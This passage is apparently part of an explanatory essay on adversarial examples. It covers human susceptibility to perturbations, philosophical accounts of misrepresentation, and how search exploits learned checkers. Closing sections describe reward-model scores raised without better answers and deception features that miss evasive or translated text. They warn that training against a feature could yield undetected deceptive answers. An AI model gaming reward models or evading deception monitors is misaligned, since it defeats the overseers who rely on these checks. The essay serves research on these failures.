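The results change when the attack comes from an adversarially trained network. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, built attacks on four versions of ResNet-50, one trained normally and three trained adversarially at different budgets. The 119 participants saw each picture for 0.2 seconds and chose among nine categories, such as dog, bird and crab.

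Attacks built on the ordinary network had almost no effect on people. Attacks built on a robust network made people choose a different category from the original about 90% of the time, at the largest limit on image changes that the team considered small. When an attack targeted a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Results were largely the same for viewing times from 0.1 to 0.8 seconds, so these errors don't depend on an unusually short glimpse.

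That budget was a total change of 30 per picture, on the measure Ilyas and colleagues used. Spread evenly, it moves each colour value by about 20 of its 255 steps, well above the usual 8. Two unrelated photographs are typically about 130 apart on this measure. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work showing that, above a budget of 20, an attacker can fool people just by pasting in a small picture of another object. Some of the altered dog pictures may therefore actually show something else.

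Two findings suggest that this is not the full explanation. Blending in a real picture of the target category had no effect at the same budget, though a blend is fainter than a pasted object. The attacks also began to steer people's choices at a budget of about 9, or roughly 6 steps per colour value. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports that changes within 8/255 that fooled multi-resolution classifiers like those described earlier quite often affected human perception in similar ways. This was an informal observation, without a controlled experiment.

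Whether such pictures fool people depends on what counts as the right answer. If the right answer is what the original photograph showed, a person who sees a cat in an altered photograph of a dog is wrong. But if the attack has drawn a cat's face over the dog's, "cat" is a reasonable answer for both a person and a network, so the network's answer is no evidence that it lacks the concept.

### Why these perturbations look meaningful

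An attacker changes whatever moves the network's score most for the least change in the pixels. In the earlier example, a classifier measures ear shape and a faint pixel pattern. To make a typical cat measure like a typical dog, the attacker has to shift the pattern by 0.04 or the ears by 2, which is 50 times as much. If the network uses both, the attacker changes the pattern, and people don't notice. Adversarial training makes the pattern useless to the network, so the attacker has to change the ears, which people also use to tell cats from dogs.

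Attacks that must work in many settings tend to look more meaningful. Elsayed and colleagues describe an altered picture of a cat that a network still called a computer after the picture was rotated or rescaled, and the picture had visibly computer-like features. In one of their own examples, an altered picture of a cat looked more like a dog when they used more networks to build the attack. An attack that has to fool ten networks can't rely on the quirks of one, so more of the allowed change to the picture goes into features that all ten share, and people seem to use some of these features too.

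These results fit the view of Ilyas and colleagues best. The four versions of ResNet-50 had the same design and differed only in their adversarial training. Discouraging the use of fragile patterns was enough to make the attacks visible to people, as that view predicts. The robust versions were no larger, so the results also count against the idea that strength alone makes concepts human-like. They don't rule out superposition. If ordinary attacks work by activating many interfering features, the perturbation should look like a meaningless mixture, and training that reduced the interference could also make it recognisable.

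The 52% result could mean that people are slightly sensitive to fragile patterns, but faint, ordinary outlines may explain part of it. Veerabadran and colleagues built their attacks on several networks, which favours features that people can use. In the experiment by Gaziv and colleagues, attacks on a single ordinary network hardly affected people. Veerabadran and colleagues also found that attacks built on transformer networks contained more edges than those built on convolutional ones. When 396 people compared the two kinds directly, they judged the transformer-based ones closer to the target category roughly 60% of the time.

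A robust network's category may only partly match the human one, even when the perturbations are meaningful. Reznik and colleagues point out that an attack can also work on people when the two categories only partly correspond, and their robust networks disagreed with people about where categories end.

Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, found another mismatch by reversing the usual attack, changing pictures heavily while keeping the network's label correct. A CIFAR-10 network still labelled pictures with almost full confidence when they looked like coloured noise, while a second network classified only 48.5% of them correctly. A pilot with five people also found a large gap between people and the network, but the sample was too small to measure it well. Adversarial training did not make the attack less successful. These results fit the view that learned categories extend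 far beyond human ones, and resistance to small changes doesn't address this kind of error.

### People have faced weaker attacks

Nobody can compute gradients through a person's brain, so in every experiment above, the attacker designed the pictures to fool networks and hoped they would also fool people. A network attacked only with pictures designed for other networks would look more robust than it is, so these experiments may also overstate how robust people are.

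In the experiment by Reznik and colleagues, the robust networks that did no better than guessing on pictures aimed at them matched people's answers 64.6% to 72.0% of the time on pictures aimed at other networks. Being the target therefore lowered a network's agreement with people by roughly 15 to 20 percentage points, and no person was ever the target. Even when untargeted, networks agreed with people less often than people agreed with each other, so this difference in targeting explains only part of the gap.

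A fairer comparison is between people and a network the attacker couldn't access either. In one such comparison, the test at 2/255, the network followed the attack far more often than people did. The difference was much smaller for attacks built on a robust network. The perturbation had to be about twice as large to disrupt people as often as it disrupted a second copy of that network, trained from a different random starting point. These comparisons still favour people, because two networks with similar designs and training data resemble each other far more than either resembles a brain.

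Guo and colleagues came closer to a direct attack by recording from 21 sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, a brain area important for recognising objects. They fitted a network to the responses, used its gradients to design new pictures, and refitted it after each session for six days. Between days two and six, the effect of the smallest perturbation grew 2.7-fold. Fifty people asked to detect that perturbation were right 51% of the time, about chance.

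The recorded sites were about a tenth as sensitive as units in an ordinary ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than units in adversarially trained networks. Changing each colour value by an average of less than two steps out of 255 could make a site respond to a picture from its least preferred category as strongly as to one from its most preferred. The fitted network only approximated the brain, so the true sensitivity is probably higher.

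Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022), in *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, replied that perception can be robust even when individual neurons are fragile. The brain may represent a category across so many neurons that disturbing one barely affects perception. They assumed that the monkey itself was not fooled, but the experiment didn't test this.

Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, have since steered neural activity at small groups of sites in three monkeys. They recorded responses on one day, fitted a model overnight and showed the altered pictures the next day. The nearly imperceptible changes strongly shifted the activity in the chosen direction and affected the other recorded activity much less. This makes a direct attack on perception more plausible, but the experiment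 did not test what the monkeys thought the pictures showed.

### A fair test

Guo and colleagues suggest applying their repeated procedure to behaviour. An experimenter would fit a network to one person's answers, use its gradients to alter new pictures, record the person's answers to those, and refit the network, repeating this over many sessions. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard*, a 2025 comparison of brain models, found that models that predicted brain responses about equally well differed greatly in their sensitivity to small perturbations. An ordinary network might therefore predict a person's answers to normal photographs well but be a poor guide to altering pictures to fool that person, so a robust network would be a better starting point.

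A fair comparison would use a small perturbation budget, such as 8/255, give people unlimited time, and let them answer "none of these". The experimenter would then attack a network in the same way, with its weights hidden and the same number of questions. People whose answers had not shaped the attack would also judge the pictures. If they still saw a dog where the targeted person confidently saw a cat, that person would have made a true adversarial error. If everyone saw a cat, the attack would have changed what the picture showed.

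The main obstacle is the number of answers a person would have to give. Guo and colleagues had about 100,000 samples for fitting their network by the last day. At one answer every two seconds, a person would need about 56 hours to give that many, and each answer would reveal less than simultaneous recordings from 21 sites. If people made confident errors as often as the network did, a network's failures under attack would no longer show that it lacks a concept. But if people resisted the attacks and the network did not, the difference could not be explained by past attacks on people being weak.

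## When a fooled network still has the concept, and when it can be relied on

Even if people resisted every attack that fools a network, it would still be unclear what, if anything, the network had got wrong. If one of its units responds to cats and also to a photograph of a dog that an attacker has altered, the disjunction problem arises again. The unit may represent "cat", in which case its response to the dog is a mistake, or it may represent "cat or altered dog", in which case the response is correct.

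### The disjunction problem

The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised this difficulty about human thought in the 1980s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, many philosophers have held that a mental state is about dogs because dogs cause it. But a fox in poor light can cause the same state. If a state represents whatever causes it, this one represents "dog or fox", and nobody could mistake a fox for a dog. This is called the disjunction problem because "dog or fox" is a disjunction, a list of alternatives joined by "or".

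*The Concept of Representation in ML* uses the problem to argue against the claim that strong models converge on a representation of reality. The evidence for that claim is correlational, and correlation also can't show which link in a causal chain a unit represents. A unit that correlates with cats correlates equally well with the light they reflect and with the resulting pixel values, which are the only input a classifier receives.

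### Causes, functions and uses

Philosophers have proposed several theories of what determines what a state represents, and the theories differ on whether the network misrepresents the altered dog. The strictest theory says that a state represents what it carries information about, and smoke carries information about fire only if there really is a fire. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that no state could then misrepresent anything. The network's response to the altered dog would be a correct use of a strange concept.

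A looser account counts only causes that operate under normal conditions. A tree usually grows one ring a year, so twelve rings mean twelve years, even though in a terrible season it may grow none. Altered dog images almost never occur unless someone makes them, so on this account the network makes a mistake when it labels one "cat". But a critic can reply that the unit represents "cat" under normal conditions and "cat or altered dog" under attack, and the account needs some independent reason to reject that reply.

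Fodor's solution was that mistakes depend on correct uses, and not the other way round. Foxes trigger the thought of a dog only because dogs do. Whether a fooled network's response counts as a mistake therefore depends on the attack. If an alteration adds a faint pattern that real cats also have, it probably works only because the unit responds to cats, so the response is a mistake. But an attack that exploits a quirk of one network, like those Nakkiran built, might still work if the unit stopped responding to cats. In that case, Fodor's theory no longer implies that the unit represents cats at all. Philosophers have raised the same objection about people, since well-placed electrodes could trigger the thought of a dog even if dogs didn't.

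Other philosophers, including Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan, hold that a state represents what evolution or learning gave it the function of indicating. Training rewarded the network for answering "cat" when the label was "cat", so on this view its response to the altered dog image is an error.

A standard objection to this view resembles the dispute about non-robust features. Suppose rabbits freeze whenever certain neurons respond to a dog. Freezing at anything that looks like a dog would have protected them just as well, so the neurons' function might be to indicate things that look like dogs. Likewise, a unit's function might be to indicate the fragile pixel pattern that helped it predict "cat", and the altered picture of a dog contains that pattern. Defenders answer that only real dogs eat rabbits, so dogs explain why the neurons were useful. The same answer works for the classifier,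 because the labels depended on the animals in the pictures and not on the pattern.

Fodor also objected that nothing separates the learning period from what follows. If the altered dog had turned up on the last day of training, the unit would have responded to it then too, so it is unclear why we should say that the network learned "cat" and not "cat or altered dog". Part of the answer is that people would have labeled the picture "dog", so training would have weakened the response. But that label means "dog" only because people use it that way, so the network's concept would come from them. This is a serious problem for a philosopher who wants to explain where meaning originally comes from, but it matters much less to someone who only wants to know whether the classifier made a mistake.

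If training determines a network's function, two networks can give the same answer to the same picture and only one of them be wrong. In the relabelling experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, some networks were trained on altered pictures of dogs labelled "cat". For those networks, "cat" was the right answer to such a picture, though it would be wrong for a network trained on correctly labelled pictures.

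An extreme case is Donald Davidson's Swampman, a molecule-for-molecule copy of a person that lightning creates by accident. In a machine version, a random number generator happens to produce the weights of a trained classifier. The resulting classifier would fail on the same pictures as the trained one, but if content depends entirely on history, none of its failures would be mistakes. The philosopher Nicholas Shea replies that such a system acquires content once it learns from feedback and settles into successful behaviour.

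Shea's theory also covers how a system uses its internal states to perform a task. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turned such ideas into testable conditions for when a system's internal activity represents a property. The activity must carry information about the property, the system must use that information for its task, and the activity must be capable of misrepresenting the property. Suppose a language model wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. A researcher who suspects that the model has taken "waltzes" for a verb can correct the activity so that it encodes a noun and see whether the judgement changes.

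For the altered dog image, as for KataGo's misjudged rings, researchers would set the relevant activity to its correct value, which here is the value a dog normally produces. If the network then classified the image as a dog, that would mean it had misrepresented the animal but could still use the concept properly. If it still classified the image as a cat, the error would have another cause.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects two parts of this approach, arguing that misrepresentation doesn't explain anything by itself and that tying representation to one task makes it less general. The second point matters for models such as CLIP, which people use for many tasks.

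Under most accounts that allow for mistakes, misclassifying the altered dog is a mistake, so a single adversarial image doesn't prove that a network lacks the concept. It is less clear whether labeling pure noise "cat" is a mistake under these accounts, because nothing in a standard classifier's training made that answer wrong.

### Artefacts that predict

The choice between "cat" and "cat or altered dog" resembles a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. He defined "grue" as green before a certain time or blue after it. If that time is still in the future, every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, yet nobody expects emeralds to turn blue. W. V. Quine suggested that evolution has led people to notice properties that are useful for prediction, such as green.

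The philosopher Cameron Buckner points out in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* that this defence of human concepts rests only on practical grounds. If a network can predict well from patterns that people don't notice, scientists might do better by using those patterns too. Protein folding may be an example. Networks predict it better than earlier models did, possibly by using patterns spread along the whole molecule that no person would recognise.

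But a pattern can help predict something without being a property of it. Buckner calls such patterns artefacts. A lens flare in a photograph shows where a lamp is, but nothing in the room has the flare's shape. Similarly, when engineers approximate a sudden jump in a signal by adding up smooth waves, the sum overshoots beside the jump, an effect called the Gibbs phenomenon. The overshoot shows where the jump is but gives the wrong value for the signal there. Anyone who knows this can safely use the overshoot to locate the jump.

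To judge whether a pattern is an artefact, Buckner proposes finding out which design choices produce it, checking whether very different methods also find it, and testing whether it helps people control the thing they study. If changing a pattern in a protein reliably produced the predicted fold, the pattern would probably not be an artefact. For images, the evidence leans towards artefacts. In 2023, Li, Wang and colleagues found that non-robust features were much less useful to networks trained without labels, and Mouton and colleagues found that most of those in medical images failed after simple distortions. The fact that people can't see the patterns is not good evidence either way. Some birds have an extra type of colour receptor and see real contrasts in plumage that people miss.

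### Human and non-human concepts

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, concludes that networks probably learn both human and non-human concepts. Developers routinely reuse parts of a trained network for new tasks, which would not work if it had learned only coincidental patterns in its first dataset. Adversarial examples suggest that some of what it learned is not human. They also suggest that networks don't learn which features should take priority, so a network could have the right concepts and still weigh them badly. For example, a network should recognize a panda by its shape even if the panda's altered fur looks like a gibbon's to the network.

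Freiesleben doubts that single units represent human concepts. He holds that part of a network represents a concept only if it responds to instances of the concept and removing or changing it affects how the network uses the concept. A well-known 2017 study compared the image regions that activated a unit with the regions that people had marked as a given concept, such as an airplane. It counted a match if the overlap was more than 4% of the two regions combined, and even its best examples reached only about 30%. In one network, up to 37 units matched "airplane". In later work, removing units lowered accuracy on the affected categories by about 8% on average, although one category lost 50%.

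These figures are evidence against single units representing concepts, but a network can also represent a concept as a direction across many units. The Golden Gate Bridge pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet meets both of Freiesleben's conditions fairly well, since it responded to the bridge and changed the model's behaviour when researchers strengthened it.

### A learned concept as the target of a search

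A network that labels an altered picture of a dog "cat" may be wrong about cats, or it may be correctly applying a stranger concept. The output is the same either way, so the distinction makes no difference to people who use the network. Whether they can rely on it depends on how its inputs arise. A classifier that sorts holiday photographs is rarely given an altered picture. But people also use learned concepts to choose among options, and searching for options that a network scores highly may turn up its errors even if nobody intends an attack.

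*Ironing Out the Squiggles* makes this argument about AI systems that judge whether an action is good. Such a system can be right almost every time on natural inputs and still be unsafe for guiding an enormous search, because the search produces inputs unlike those the system was tested on.

A simple calculation shows how this happens. Suppose that one proposal in 10,000 is good, and that a checker approves every good proposal but also one bad one in 10,000. In a test on 1,000 random proposals, it would make no mistakes about nine times out of ten. If people sent it proposals of which half were good, only about one approved proposal in 10,000 would be bad. Now let a computer generate 100,000 random proposals and keep those the checker approves:

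Good proposals approved: 100,000 × 1/10,000 = 10

Bad proposals approved: 99,990 × 1/10,000 ≈ 10

The checker is still right 99.99% of the time, but half of the proposals it approves are bad because good proposals are about as rare as its errors.

A search guided by the checker's score does worse. Suppose it starts from a random proposal and keeps making small changes that raise the score, and that 100 checks are enough to get a bad proposal approved. The same 100,000 checks can then turn 1,000 random proposals into about 1,000 approved ones. On average, only one random proposal in 10,000 is good, so nearly all the approved ones are bad, unless the changes that raised their scores also improved them. The checker's error rate on random proposals no longer limits how many bad ones it approves. Attacks on image classifiers work the same way. Reward models are also checkers, and attackers have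 raised the scores these models give without improving the answers.

A second checker would help if its errors were independent of the first one's. After the random search, it would approve all ten good proposals and, on average, only 0.001 of the ten bad ones. But adversarial examples often transfer between models. If the second checker shared half of the first one's errors, about five bad proposals would remain.

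*Ironing Out the Squiggles* is fairly hopeful that training can remove such errors. It quotes a 2018 exchange between the AI alignment researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano. Yudkowsky expected learned categories to keep odd flaws that a powerful search could find and that more computing power alone would not remove. Christiano thought that classifying every altered picture correctly takes a larger model and more data than classifying most of them correctly, but that adversarial training would probably work with enough of both.

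The essay sides cautiously with Christiano. One reason is an adversarially trained digit classifier for which an attack had to erase part of a 9's loop to turn it into a 4 or a 7. Another is the experiment by Gaziv and colleagues, in which attacks on robust networks also changed what people saw. The essay also notes that image generators draw faces with nostrils, which counts against an older worry that an AI system's values would leave something out. But a generator only has to produce a typical face, whereas a search looks for the highest-scoring input, which may be nothing like a typical one.

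A reader replied in the comments that adversarial training requires developers to know which changes an attacker can make and what the right answers are. For photographs, they can assume that changing each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range won't turn a dog into something else. A plan has no such safe distance, because adding the word "not" can reverse it. People could judge each new plan instead, but that would be slow, and a search might find plans that fool them too. This objection seems right about the method as it stands. The successes with digits and photographs depend on a limit on the size of the changes, and a search over plans wouldn't stay within one. In Go, where an attacker can play any legal move, nine rounds of adversarial training still left KataGo open to new attacks.

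### What a feature label tells you

Interpretability researchers hope to read a model's concepts directly instead of inferring them from its answers. They often use sparse autoencoders to find features, then label each one, for example "deception", based on a few texts that activate it strongly. Like the model's concepts, these labels are learned and tested mostly on ordinary inputs, so they may also be unreliable on unusual ones.

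*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) found that a label can name the right concept but leave out where the feature stops tracking it. Serbian is a good test because a fixed rule converts text between its two alphabets without changing the words or meaning. Features still responded differently to the two versions of the same sentence, a difference that someone who read only one version would miss.

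Stronger models help only in part. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared features from language models with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. Labels for the larger model's features were more accurate than the smaller model's on texts like those the autoencoder had learned from, but about as accurate on other texts. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but many image classifiers also gain more accuracy on familiar inputs than on others.

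A feature can also miss a concept that the model has encoded. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) compared two ways of recognising categories of photographs, using a score out of 1 that penalises misses and false alarms. A simple classifier that read the original representation scored about 0.998. The best combinations of features from two kinds of autoencoder scored 0.897 and 0.752. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the simple classifier had more help from labels, but the gap is large.

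Deliberate changes make this worse. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* that very small changes to a text could switch off most of the autoencoder features they targeted. Even replacing one word with a synonym changed about 30% of the most active features. Yet simple classifiers using the model's own activity still detected the text's general topic or tone almost as often as before. The autoencoder was therefore more fragile than the model's representation, at least for broad concepts. The test doesn't show whether the narrower concepts named by the labels also survived.

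Even a reliable label would not show that the model uses the feature. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes two claims, that researchers can read a feature from a model's activity and that the model relies on it, and ties both to a stated set of inputs. Williams and colleagues describe why this distinction matters for detecting lies. Researchers had trained classifiers to read from a language model's activity whether a statement was true, and one team presented these readings as the model's internal beliefs. The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann found that such classifiers generalised poorly, and argued that a state counts as a belief only if it drives the model's behaviour. Other researchers then built broader datasets and changed the model's activity directly to see whether its answers changed.

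If a "deception" feature has passed tests on ordinary conversations, its activity is a good reason to look more closely at a similar conversation. Its inactivity is weaker evidence that there is no deception, especially in another language or when someone has tried to avoid detection. If developers rewarded a model for keeping the feature inactive, training would in effect search for answers that do so, which could include deceptive answers that the feature misses. Before using the feature this way, developers would need to search for such answers at least as hard as the training would.
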